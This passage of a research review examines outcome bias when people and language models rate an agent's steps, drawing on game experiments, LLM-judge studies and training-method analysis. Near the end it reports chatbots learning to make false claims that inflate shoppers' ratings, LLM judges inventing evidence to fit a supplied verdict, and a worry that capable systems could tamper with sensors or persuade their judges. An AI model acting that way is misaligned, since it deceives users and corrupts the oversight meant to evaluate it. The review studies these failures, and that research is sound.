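If the simple environment has clear, decisive moves and the complex one has obscure moves that barely matter, the correct gap is about the same in both. The result should make a large difference to a move's rating only when the move is both decisive and hard to judge. An example in four-in-a-row might be a quiet move that prepares two threats at once.

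Any gap beyond these is bias. Suppose the rater, like the coach in Lefgren and colleagues' model, multiplies her odds by an extra 1.5 after a win and divides them by 1.5 after a loss. The gap then grows from 6 points to 9 for the clear, decisive move, and from 4 points to 23 for the obscure, slight one. She is equally biased in both cases, but the same change in odds moves a probability less when it is close to 1. So an experiment that found a larger excess in a complex environment would not show that complexity makes people more biased. To test that, the researcher would have to compare the changes in odds.

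Complexity could also make the bias itself worse. Someone who has learned from short games that wins usually follow good moves may assume the same of long games. If she treats a move that barely affects the result as decisive, her ratings of it after a win and after a loss will differ by 64 points when they should differ by 4.

The prediction that simple environments prevent outcome bias may hold only for obvious moves. Almost anyone would give the top mark to completing a row of four, whether the game was won or lost. People may still show considerable bias when they rate close calls. Baron and Hershey's students knew the risk of the heart operation, and Brownback and Kuhn's principals knew exactly what each purchased number was worth, yet the result influenced both groups. The decisions they judged were easy to evaluate but neither perfect nor terrible, so people could plausibly rate them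 higher or lower.

How useful the outcome is for judging a move also depends on what makes the environment complex. Long delays and chance weaken the link between a move and the result. Having many options makes a move harder to judge but doesn't necessarily weaken that link. When information is hidden, the end of a game can even be more useful to a rater, because it often reveals cards or roles that she couldn't see earlier, although she shouldn't fault the agent for anything it couldn't have known.

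How often the agent wins also matters. In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026), people and four language-model agents played three hard games many times. The median person's win rate at Four in a Row rose from 0% in the first ten games to 10% in the last ten, and none of the agents improved at any of the games. The researchers concluded that wins and losses alone were too insensitive a measure of learning.

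Results can be just as uninformative about moves when nearly every game is a loss. Suppose an agent wins 4% of the time after a good move and 1% after a bad one. A loss multiplies the odds that the move was good by only 0.97, because the agent would probably have lost anyway, while a win multiplies them by 4. A rater who marks moves down after every loss would be punishing the agent for having a strong opponent. A strong opponent can make even a simple game hard to win.

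### How well people judge moves without the result

How much a rater needs to know the result depends on how well she can judge moves without it. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) asked 20 students to teach a program in a very simple environment. The program had to drive a car out of a valley, but the car's engine was too weak to climb the hill directly. The solution is to keep accelerating in whichever direction the car is already moving, so that it swings higher each time. The researchers explained this solution to all the students before they began.

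Ten students approved or disapproved of the program's latest action, and the other ten told it which way to accelerate next. Both groups had about half a second per step and could also do nothing. The suggestions were almost twice as accurate as the critiques when measured against the best policy (t = 14.58). Because accuracy can't exceed 100%, the critiques can't have been right much more than half the time, which is about as accurate as random guessing.

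The students probably understood the problem, so Bignold and colleagues suspect that the critiques arrived too late. A late critique applies to the program's next action, which may well be different because an untrained program acts largely at random. Delay matters less for suggestions, which usually remain correct because the best direction rarely changes from one step to the next. The errors support this explanation, since suggestions were least accurate in the middle of the valley, where the best direction changes, while errors in critiques had no obvious pattern.

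A rater who can pause a recording would not have this problem, so the experiment is better evidence about live feedback than about people's ability to judge moves. Its small groups are another weakness. The researchers also set their threshold for statistical significance at 0.1146, exactly the p-value of one of their comparisons, so their weaker findings deserve little trust. The difference in accuracy is large enough that the choice of threshold does not undermine it.

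On average, 66% of a student's critiques were positive, and the lowest share for any student was 57%. The students gave this feedback while the agent was still trying to get the car out, so the final result can't explain why most of it was positive. Bignold and colleagues think people are more inclined to comment on actions they consider correct. If raters were similarly generous about a game they knew the agent had won, a researcher without a comparison group that didn't know the outcome could easily mistake their generosity for an effect of the win.

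People who have plenty of time may still not look far ahead. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how more than 1,000 people reasoned about 121 board games, almost all of them new to the participants. Most of the games were variations on getting several pieces in a row. In one experiment, 238 people saw only the rules and an empty board, and estimated how likely a draw was and which player had the advantage.

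A model that simulated about six games, with each player looking just one move ahead, explained 81% of the variation in people's average estimates, about as much as any model could given how much people disagreed. A model that searched about five moves ahead explained only 65%. Shallow thinking gave people fairly accurate estimates, which tracked the results of perfect play in the 78 games for which Collins and colleagues could calculate them (R² = 0.62).

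These people were judging whole games, and raters may judge moves differently. But imagining six games would be a noisy way to judge a move. In the invented position where blocking wins 40% of the time and playing elsewhere wins 10%, a rater who imagined six games after each move would rank the two moves correctly 83% of the time and in the wrong order 5% of the time. For two early moves that win 52% and 48% of the time, she would rank them correctly 44% of the time, in the wrong order 33% of the time, and otherwise see no difference. So she needs the most help with early moves, but the game's result is least informative about them.

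The difficulty of predicting a move can also vary a lot within one game. In the experiment by Koujalgi and colleagues, 86 people predicted four moves by the same four-in-a-row program on a 36-square board. Only 10 of them got the first move right, 3 the second and 3 the third, but 80 got the fourth, which won the game. Many of the wrong answers were reasonable. For the second move, 62% of people chose the same wrong square, which the program had ranked among its four best options.

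The results suggest that a position can be simple or complex in any game, although they concern predicting moves rather than rating them. A researcher comparing an easy game with a hard one would also have to check that the moves chosen from one were not more obvious than those from the other.

A rater can also misjudge a move because she misunderstands how the environment works. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang ran a randomised trial in which 211 people helped plan an elf's route to a cookie across a grid full of holes. Some read that the ground was stable, and others that it was slippery. In the researchers' model of slippery ground, the elf had a one-in-three chance of slipping towards a hole from any tile beside it. The elf lost 100 points for falling in and 1 point for an ordinary step. Walking beside the holes is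 therefore a sensible short cut on stable ground but reckless on slippery ground.

People gave feedback on the elf's routes by choosing between pairs of them, correcting them, and placing obstacles to block parts they disliked. Those who had read that the ground was slippery favoured safer routes, partly because they thought the elf was more likely to slip. This belief accounted for 0.59 standard deviations of the effect among people who had seen the ground pictured as dry grass, and 0.33 among those who had seen it pictured as ice.

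Nobody saw the elf carry out a plan, so no result could have influenced the feedback. But seeing a result would have helped raters judge the steps. Suppose a rater thinks the ground is equally likely to be stable or slippery, and then watches the elf walk past three holes. If the elf slips into one, she knows the ground is slippery and should lower her rating of every step along an edge, even on other routes. If it gets past all three, the probability that the ground is slippery drops to 0.23, and she should rate those steps higher.

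In an unfamiliar environment, raters who know the result may therefore give very different ratings from raters who don't, even if neither group is biased. The difference should shrink if everyone first learns how the environment works, as Bignold and colleagues' students did.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

Sometimes people have to know the result because their task is to explain it. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, 26 players each fought six short naval battles with five aircraft. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend the player's aircraft carrier, and another recommended how many to send to attack the enemy's. The players decided once a minute for up to seven minutes and saw their score at the end.

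Players generally scored higher when they sent out defenders late and gradually, while the timing of their attack mattered less. Yet after a bad result, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late in the next game, even if they kept the same defensive strategy. They were more likely to keep their timing after a good result (p = 0.002). The researchers interpret this as players blaming the wrong decision for the result.

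The players may have changed how they played for other reasons. Delaying the attack keeps aircraft in reserve, which may have seemed like a way to improve the defence. The battles also varied in difficulty, so some players may have been adapting to the next battle rather than correcting mistakes in the last one. The researchers inferred blame from changes in play, although they had also asked the players when each adviser had been wrong. Because all the players knew the score, the experiment can't show which decisions they would have blamed without knowing it.

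For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 records of AI agents failing at tasks such as programming and planning trips. They asked 22 graduate students in computer science to find the earliest step that introduced the decisive error and that no later step repaired. In one record, an agent treated the nightly price of a room as the price of a two-night stay. A later check corrected the budget for food and activities but not the lodging total, which stayed wrong to the end.

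The median record had 145 steps, with 48 of them after the faulty one. Some records had more than one annotator, which allowed the researchers to compare 310 pairs of answers:

| Comparison of the two answers | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same step | 40.3% |
| Same step or within five steps | 50.3% |
| More than 20 steps apart | 38.1% |
| Same responsible role, such as planner or checker | 66.1% |

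The annotators clearly agreed more often than chance would predict, since two people choosing at random from 145 steps would agree less than 1% of the time. But they tended to blame either steps close to each other or steps in quite different parts of the record.

Outcome bias can increase agreement because it pushes people in a common direction, so the 40% agreement is not a sign of bias. If every annotator blamed the last action before the failure, they would agree perfectly and usually be wrong. Annotators disagree when they make different errors or when a record has more than one defensible answer. For example, if each annotator independently found the right step 63% of the time and no two wrong answers matched, pairs would agree 40% of the time without any bias. The low agreement therefore shows that the task was difficult, but not whether knowing about the failure helped or misled the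 annotators, since all of them knew about it.

Knowing the outcome must have helped the annotators find errors because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a faulty step may not be recognisable as an error when it occurs. An annotator who knows that the agent failed also knows there is a mistake to find, and she can work backwards from the wrong total to the hotel price. But she may also judge other doubtful steps more harshly than she would have in a successful run. We can't check this with these annotations, because they cover only failed runs and mark only one faulty step per record.

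### Reading a null result

If the missing experiment found no significant difference between ratings made with and without knowledge of the outcome, the outcome could still have influenced raters, because the ratings may have had little room to change. If 95% of people would call a move good without knowing the result, and learning that it led to a win doubles the odds that they do so, the figure rises to only 97%. If 50% would call it good without knowing the result, the same doubling raises the figure to 67%.

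An experiment with 43 people in each of two groups, the size Koujalgi and colleagues used, could miss either change. The 95% margin of error would be about 8 percentage points for the obvious move and 20 for the doubtful one.

A finer scale sometimes helps to detect differences between groups. Koujalgi and colleagues first marked each prediction of the program's move right or wrong, and found no significant differences between groups that had seen different explanations of the program. When they gave partial credit for predicting a square that the program had ranked highly, they found one. In a second game with only four options, they found no difference even with finer scoring. They accept that some ceiling effects are real, because almost everyone can spot a winning move. Including moves on which people disagree would address those.

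Experiments also commonly miss effects because their groups are too small. An experiment with 20 raters in each group would more often than not miss an effect as large as the one Toubia and colleagues found in the heart case. The effect on one move in a long game may well be smaller.

Averaging ratings across won and lost games can also hide an effect. If knowing the result raises ratings by 10 points in won games and lowers them by 10 in lost games, the average change over equal numbers of both is zero, even though the difference between their ratings has shifted by 20 points.

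To show that an effect is negligible, a researcher needs an equivalence test. Before collecting data, she decides on the smallest difference that would matter, such as 5 points. She calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two groups, and concludes that they are equivalent only if the whole interval lies between −5 and +5. An interval from −1 to 3 would pass, but one from −4 to 12 would fail, even though it includes zero and the difference is therefore not significant.

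When Zhang and colleagues removed one component of their automatic method for finding faulty steps, its accuracy fell from 28% to 22%. The drop wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.17 after correction for several tests), but they warn that this does not make the two versions equivalent.

Shaheen and colleagues were less careful. The belief about slipping had a larger effect on people who had seen grass than on those who had seen ice, by 0.27 standard deviations (95% interval −0.10 to 0.64). Because the interval includes zero, they took this as confirmation that the effect does not depend on the pictures. But the average effect was only 0.46, so the difference between the groups could be larger than the average effect. If they had set a margin of 0.2 in advance, the result would have failed an equivalence test, because the 90% interval, roughly −0.04 to 0.58, extends beyond that margin.

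The same error is easy to make when comparing environments. For example, knowing the result might raise ratings of moves in won games by 8 points in a complex game (p = 0.03) and by 5 points in a simple one (p = 0.20). This wouldn't show that knowing the result matters only in the complex game. The researcher has to test the 3-point difference between the two effects directly, and with similar numbers of raters in each game, that difference is less certain than either effect alone.

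Even a true effect of zero can reflect poor judgement. For a decisive move that the rater has only a 60% chance of judging correctly, the probability that the move was good should be 64 percentage points higher after a win than after a loss. If she rates it the same either way, she has ignored the outcome, which was her best evidence.

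## Language models as judges of an agent's steps

The experiment missing for human raters is much easier to run on language models, because a model starts each new session with no memory of the last one. A researcher can therefore have the same model rate the same action twice, once from a record that stops at that action and once from the full record. The question also matters in practice because, as Brown and colleagues note, agents now produce more long records than people can grade, so developers increasingly leave the grading to another model.

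The test works only if the outcome wasn't in the model's training data. *HindsightBench* (2026) describes this problem for historical cases. Even when the prompt says it is September 2008, the model's answer can reflect training data about the months that followed, so removing the outcome from the record may not hide it. Newly generated games avoid this problem.

The model also has to stay the same between the two ratings. *trajectory-judge* (2026) had a model judge agents' final replies in August and again in October. Given identical input, the model made the same decision on only 289 of 400 trajectories. Both ratings should therefore be collected on the same day, and repeating each one would show how much it varies on its own.

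### The same action with and without what followed

In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had six language models score an agent's actions with and without seeing what happened afterwards. The agent typed commands such as "open microwave" in a simulated household, and the models scored each action from 0 to 1 on whether it had contributed usefully to the goal. The researchers masked any label showing whether the task had succeeded, but the full record often makes that obvious. The experiment therefore tested the effect of seeing everything after the action, not the outcome alone.

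For one analysis, they used 167 trajectories containing 2,849 actions, apparently all from successful runs, and revealed what happened after each action in stages. They ranked the actions in each trajectory by score and measured how far each action moved from its original rank. The text reports averages for JEV, a commercial model that returns choices and scores instead of prose. Adding the environment's immediate response moved actions by 1.95 places on average, and showing the full trajectory moved them by 3.30.

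The trajectories averaged about 17 actions, and shuffling the actions at random would move each one by about 5.7 places. By that comparison, the later record changed the rankings a lot. Much of the change did not depend on knowing the ending, since the immediate response alone shifted the rankings considerably. Some of the change may be noise, because actions with similar scores easily swap places.

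In one trajectory, the agent had to put a heated mug in a cabinet. It put the mug away cold, took it out again, heated it and put it back. JEV's scores for six of the 12 steps were:

| Action | Record stops at the action | With the immediate response | Full trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Take the mug out | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
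| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Put the hot mug in the cabinet | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Opening the microwave rose from last place to fourth, while putting the cold mug away fell from third to seventh. The immediate response had made the misjudgement worse because it confirmed that the mug was in the cabinet. JEV made the same kind of mistake when it chose the actions itself. It completed 70.8% of household tasks whose two parts could be done in either order, but only 14.7% of those in which one part had to come first.

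The average score rose from 0.51 to 0.62, but five of the 12 scores fell, and a pointless second look around the room stayed near the bottom (0.25 and 0.23). This is some evidence that success doesn't simply make every action look better, though it comes from only one trajectory. A stronger test would include failed runs, to check, for example, whether JEV would still have scored opening the microwave at 0.76 if the agent had then run out of time.

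### More accurate or only different

A large shift in the rankings doesn't mean the new rankings are better. Even with the full trajectory, JEV scored a detour, putting the cold mug away (0.60), above a necessary step, going to the microwave (0.50). The record also shows that the agent opened the microwave before heating the mug, but not whether it had to. A researcher could find out by replaying the task without opening the microwave.

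Liu and colleagues offer a standard for accuracy. They used the recorded states of the environment to label some actions as milestones, which achieve a subgoal such as heating the mug, and others as no-ops, which change nothing and reveal nothing new. An accurate judge should score milestones higher than no-ops. On 462 trajectories, JEV's average scores with the full record were 0.66 for milestones, 0.30 for no-ops and 0.44 for all other actions.

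However, they applied this standard only to scores made with the full trajectory visible. Their result shows that those scores contain real information about the actions, but not that they are more accurate than scores from a partial record. The standard is also coarse. Opening the microwave probably counts as neither a milestone nor a no-op, so the standard can't be used to tell whether 0.20 or 0.76 is more accurate.

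The wording of the question greatly affected the scores. Liu and colleagues also asked for the probability that the agent would complete the task if it took this action and then continued as usual, which is the action value, Q(s,a). With this wording, JEV's averages were 0.63 for milestones, 0.58 for no-ops and 0.60 for the rest. A judge that can see the whole run can answer this question with the run's outcome, which is the same for every action in the run.

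The best evidence on accuracy is indirect. Liu and colleagues trained a small language model on the household tasks and on simulated online shopping, adding JEV's scores to the usual reward for success. More accurate scores should make the trained model perform better.

| What JEV scored | What JEV saw | Success on household tasks | Success on shopping tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reward for success only) | – | 72.8% | 56.8% |
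| Chance of success | Record up to the action | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Chance of success | Full trajectory | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Useful contribution | Record up to the action | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Useful contribution | Full trajectory | 82.9% | 71.4% |

When the question was about the action's contribution, giving the judge the full trajectory raised success by 4.6 and 4.8 percentage points. When the question was about the chance of success, the full trajectory lowered success on household tasks by 9.7 points and made almost no difference on shopping. This suggests that information about what happened later improves ratings only if the question separates the action from the outcome. The gains of under 5 points are uncertain, because the researchers tested each trained model with three random seeds, which doesn't show how much the results would change if the models were trained again.

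*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) applies a stricter standard to records of failed tasks on which several AI agents had worked together. It defines a step as a decisive error if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have turned the failure into a success. But three experts applied this definition by reading the records, without rerunning the tasks, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. They also knew that every task had failed. If that knowledge misled them, a model misled in the same way would appear more accurate, when scored against their answers, than one that wasn't.

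*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports results for a judge using the older model GPT-4o on records from a hand-built team of agents. The judge named the responsible agent 59.8% of the time when it saw the full record and 49.4% when it read one step at a time. With the full record, it found the right step only 6.9% of the time. Even low scores like this can overstate a judge's ability. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies the position of the labelled error as the main confound, since a judge can score well by guessing where errors usually fall.

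### Lessons from a chance failure

In a household task, later events are evidence about an earlier step. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested what happens when they are not. Some agents write themselves a short lesson after each task and read it before the next. If a good decision fails because of bad luck, the agent may write that it should stop making that decision.

Nakayashiki invented 256 recurring tasks, each with two tools and a log showing that one was clearly more reliable. Nakayashiki scripted a run in which an agent used one of the tools, and assigned the run either a success or a temporary failure. A language model wrote a lesson from that run. A new session of the same model then received the log, the previous result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

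After the better of two tools failed by chance, the 11 models in the study chose the worse one 11.6% of the time on average if they had read the lesson from that failure, and 0.4% of the time if they had read an irrelevant note instead. The log and the report of the failure were the same in both cases. In a sample task, the better tool had worked in 202 of 240 runs and the other in 145 of 240. One more failure lowers the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, still far above the other's 60.4%.

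Some of this switching may have been reasonable. When the log contained no information about whether failures were independent, the lesson's effect was about 18 percentage points, but a model might have good reason to suspect that a tool that had just failed was still broken. When the log contained a statement that failures were independent one-off events, switching was an error, and the effect was about 4 points.

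A lucky success of the worse tool had no detectable effect. The models chose that tool again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. One possible reason is that the instructions after a failure asked the model to think about why the run had failed, which implies that something was wrong with it. When the models got the same neutral instructions after both results and could say that nothing needed to change, they chose the worse tool less often after a chance failure, 3.1% of the time. Nakayashiki made both changes at once, so it isn't clear which one helped.

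These are choices about the next run rather than ratings of the last one, so a model could have considered the original decision sound and still switched tools. The lesson also repeated the news of the failure, which may have contributed to the result. The study had no condition that repeated the news without advice.

### Outcomes and facts of past cases

A judge may also see how similar cases ended. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a written policy, a request such as a refund claim, and three past cases. They changed the decisions recorded for those cases separately from the facts. Their main experiment used 65 requests that were close calls for one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

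Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised that model's approval rate by 41.7 percentage points. But when no decisions were shown, its approval rate was 26.2 points lower after cases whose facts supported approval than after cases whose facts supported denial. This resembles the contrast effect in ratings of Atari games.

Human annotators judged 40 of the requests, and the contrast had about the same effect on those they would approve (24.6 points) as on those they would deny (23.3 points), although the comparison is imprecise. If the contrast were sound because strong past cases reveal what a weak request lacks, it should mainly affect requests that deserve denial.

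Varying whole cases would have hidden most of this, because the two effects partly cancelled each other out. When the recorded decisions matched the facts, the model approved 44.1% of requests after approved cases and 28.7% after denied ones, a difference of only 15 points. Comparing won games with lost ones has the same weakness.

The 41.7 points do not measure outcome bias, because the recorded decisions belonged to other cases, and past decisions can legitimately guide how to apply a policy that leaves room for discretion. The effect also depended on close similarity to the request. In a separate run, it was 42.7 points with near-copies of the request and 9.0 with near-copies of a different request under the same policy.

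### A verdict supplied in advance

Brown and colleagues found that a false verdict supplied in advance misled their judges, even though the judges could run code, inspect files and query databases.

The researchers identified three ways in which this happened. In over-trust, the judge investigated properly and stated the correct conclusion, but then gave the verdict it had been supplied with. In hallucination, it invented evidence or a requirement to support that verdict. In under-investigation, it stopped investigating at the first sign that the verdict was right. Over-trust was the most common failure in the two Claude models, while the three failures were more evenly spread in the two smaller models.

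Under-investigation is close to the selective search that confirmation bias predicts in people. In over-trust, by contrast, the judge had already found and correctly interpreted the evidence, so making it look harder would not alone fix the problem. The supplied verdicts also sometimes led judges to correct their own mistakes, occasionally by prompting a check they had skipped.

### What carries over to people

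The same reasoning applies to human raters. A rater who knows that the agent won can answer yes to "Would it succeed after this move?" for every move, without assessing any of them. Asking a rater why the agent failed presupposes that it made a mistake, even if it made none. A rater may also change her ratings after seeing the full record because she now understands what a move was for, which isn't outcome bias.

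The sizes of the effects do not carry over from people to language models, because they differ too much even between models. In Nakayashiki's study, three models never chose the worse tool after a chance failure of the better one, while Qwen 3.8 Max did so 39.1% of the time after reading its own lesson. Nakayashiki also cites a 2024 study by Almeida and colleagues in which hindsight affected judgements of legal responsibility much more in language models than in people.

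Similar behaviour can also have different causes. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that models' overall choices in a learning task looked like people's, but the models relied far more on the most recent results. Small changes in wording can also affect people and models differently. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two as largely equal. Changing one word from "won" to "lost" might have a similar effect, so the human experiment still needs human raters.

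## Whether to show raters the result

If raters do give moves higher marks after a win, the harm depends on how a developer uses the marks. Some training methods work well despite the error, but with others the agent could learn from it to delay winning.

Suppose a rater knows the advantage of every move but adds a bonus, k, whenever the agent went on to win. Her tilted rating is

A(s,a) + kW

where W is 1 after a win and 0 after a loss. Over many games in which the agent makes this move in this situation, it wins a share Q(s,a) of them, so W averages Q(s,a). Because Q(s,a) equals V(s) plus A(s,a), we can write her average rating in two ways:

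A(s,a) + kQ(s,a) = (1 + k)A(s,a) + kV(s)

V(s) is the same for every move in a situation, so the bonus leaves those moves in the right order and even widens the gaps between them. But it also favours moves made in strong positions over moves made in weak ones. With k = 0.5, the averages for two new examples and two from the invented four-in-a-row positions are:

| Move | V(s) | Q(s,a) | A(s,a) | Average rating |
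|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad move in a winning position | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.10 | +0.30 |
| Good move in a losing position | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Playing A4 instead of completing the row | 0.93 | 0.65 | −0.28 | +0.045 |
| Blocking the opponent's three in a row | 0.30 | 0.40 | +0.10 | +0.30 |

The bad move in the winning position ranks above the good move in the losing one and ties with the block. Even A4 has a positive average. With this bonus, a bad move averages above zero unless it gives up more than a third of the agent's chances of winning.

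### Which training methods the bonus harms

The safest methods compare only moves made in the same situation. COACH, which MacGlashan and colleagues designed to treat human feedback as the advantage, can work this way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) gives its average update as

E[∇ log π(a|s) × f]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in situation s, ∇ log π(a|s) is the adjustment that would make that choice more likely, and f is the feedback. Adding the same amount to f for every action in a situation doesn't change the average update, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and so cannot all rise. The term kV(s) therefore drops out, leaving (1 + k)A(s,a), and the average update is in the right direction but larger.

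*Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) relies on this cancellation to prove that a modified COACH works when the feedback is the exact advantage. But the modified algorithm also counts each rating as feedback on earlier moves in the game. This is harmless with exact advantages, because the advantages of later moves average zero, but with the bonus, later ratings average kV(s). A move then gets credit for every later move in a game the agent wins, so long wins earn more credit than short ones.

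In the position where the program has three in a row, completing the row ends the game and earns 0.07 + 0.5 = 0.57. If the program always makes exactly two more moves after A4, the ratings from A4 onwards add up to −0.28 + 3 × 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.695 on average, so it would learn to play A4 instead of completing the row. Even if each later rating counted 10% less than the one before it, A4 would still earn more, at 0.60.

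*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) contrasts COACH with TAMER, the framework used in the Tetris experiment. TAMER treats feedback as a reward that does not depend on how the agent currently plays. The bonus does no harm on average if the agent picks the move with the highest predicted rating in its current position. But if the agent plans ahead to maximize this reward over time, it too has an incentive to prolong games it is winning.

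Comparisons across situations matter when a program searches for a solution. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) studied language models that solve maths problems by keeping a few partial solutions, trying several next steps from each and retaining the highest-scoring ones. In one example, scoring by Q keeps a step that lowers the chance of success by 0.05 and drops one that raises it by 0.20, because the worse step started from a more promising partial solution. A larger bonus makes a tilted rating more like Q, so the rating leads to this mistake more often.

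Setlur and colleagues still include Q in their step scores. They add a multiple of the advantage to it, as a tilted rating does, although they measure the advantage with a different model from the one they are training. Earlier automatic step scores improved accuracy by only 1 to 2% over training on final answers alone, and theirs improved it by more than 6%. A search benefits from promising positions as well as good steps, so some weight on Q is reasonable. The raters' bonus is harder to defend because nobody chose its size, and a developer who also rewards the final result would count that result twice.

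Even when the bonus cancels out on average, it adds noise. Setlur and colleagues point out that training an agent on the exact advantages of its own play gives the same average update as training it on results alone. Accurate ratings can still help because they are less noisy than results, but the bonus puts the noise back. Suppose two early moves win 52% and 48% of the time, with advantages of +0.02 and −0.02. A rater without the bonus would rank them correctly from one game each. With k = 0.5, she would rank them the wrong way round whenever the better move lost and the worse one won, which happens 23% of the time. She would have to rate about 140 games of each before the gap between the two moves' average ratings reached twice its standard error.

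A coarse scale makes this worse. In the 2019 version of COACH, the feedback could only be −1, 0 or 1. A rater who used only −1 and 1 would give the worse early move a 1 in every game the agent won and a −1 in the rest. The move's marks would average −0.04, so the feedback would barely discourage the agent from making it.

A bonus that is larger for ambiguous moves does more damage, because it can make a worse move rate higher than a better one in the same situation. Suppose the agent wins 85% of the time after one move and 75% after another, and chooses each half the time, so V is 0.80. After a win, raters add 0.1 to the better move, which is easy to judge, and 0.5 to the worse one, which is hard to judge. The better move's average rating is then 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.135, and the worse one's is −0.05 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.325. COACH's cancellation cannot remove this bonus, because its average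 now depends on the move as well as the situation. An agent trained on such ratings would learn to prefer moves that people find hard to judge, at least in positions where it usually wins.

### The case for letting raters see what happened

The rater in these calculations knew the advantage of every move, so she could learn nothing from the result. Real raters often have to predict where an action will lead, and the system they are rating may influence that prediction.

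In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues studied chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper who rates the conversation as soon as it ends is partly rating how well she expects her purchase to turn out. Training a chatbot on those ratings therefore rewards it for raising her expectations, even with false claims. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target.

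They propose a remedy called Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation. The shopper, who may be simulated, decides what to buy. A world model, a program that predicts consequences, then simulates the outcome, and the evaluator sees that outcome before rating the chatbot.

Liang and colleagues express the difference as two expected values. The foresight value is what the shopper expects to gain, given her beliefs after the conversation, which the chatbot can change. The hindsight value uses the world model's beliefs instead. If the world model is not given the conversation, the chatbot cannot influence those beliefs, so errors in them give the chatbot no reason to lie. The argument holds even when the world model is a copy of the chatbot.

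They also prove a limit on the error from showing only part of the future. If the evaluator sees N further steps, what she misses can change the difference in value between two trajectories by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the step before, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit falls from 9 when N is 0 to 0.05 when N is 50. However, the theorem assumes that the evaluator correctly values everything she sees, apart from random error, which leaves no room for outcome bias. It also concerns the value of a whole trajectory and not the advantage of one action.

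Liang and colleagues scored each purchase in their experiments by its true value to the shopper. Buying a product without the feature she needed scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. If she bought a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid. A language model played the shopper and supplied 10,000 comparisons for training.

In one set of results, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its advice had a true value of −0.71. Training on ratings given after a simulated outcome lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised true value to +0.18. True value was still +0.12 when the chatbot's own, weaker model simulated the outcomes, which supports the claim that the simulation need not be very accurate.

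They also tested chatbots trained in each way on 200 people, who rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning the outcome:

| Training feedback | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True value | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

Before they knew the outcome, people could hardly tell the chatbots apart. This is strong evidence that advance ratings can fail when the rater depends on the system for information. It is weaker evidence about how people should give training feedback, because a language model gave the feedback in this study, though in a separate check the model's preferences matched most people's in all 10 scenarios tested.

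Showing raters only part of the outcome can also make them miss other problems. In one example, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained on simulated outcomes recommended one for $950 without mentioning another that met her needs for $770. The simulated outcome would have shown her only that the dishwasher had adjustable racks, so she would have had no reason to complain.

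### How simulation differs from one lucky game

A shopper who finds that her television lacks 8K resolution knows for certain that the chatbot's claim was false. Luck plays little part in that result, so outcome bias is unlikely to distort her judgement. A single win in four-in-a-row is much weaker evidence of whether a move was good. The closest equivalent of hindsight simulation would be to play out the rest of the game many times and show the rater the totals. Over 100 playouts, a few lucky games would hardly change those totals.

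Playouts remove most of the noise, but a move still benefits from being played in a strong position. If the rater raises her score in proportion to the win rate she sees, she adds about kQ(s,a), the same amount she added on average when she saw one result per game. To judge the move, she also needs the win rate from the position before the program moved.

### The case for judging in advance

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, an organisation then building an AI research assistant, argue that developers should supervise the steps of a system's reasoning instead of its final results. One reason they give is that many important tasks, such as long-range forecasting, have no results yet when raters must judge the work. People already trust some work before seeing its results. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work, for example, because they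 understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

Their other reason is that a capable system may find it easier to produce a good-looking result than a good one. It might tamper with the sensors that record the result, or corrupt the institutions that assess it. In a long task, it could persuade the people who will judge the result to like what it did. A rater who waits for the result before judging would then reward the manipulation.

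Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that optimising a whole system for its results almost always improves those results, at least as measured. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained that way replaced more structured ones and work much better. So their case for supervising steps is mostly about effects that aren't measured.

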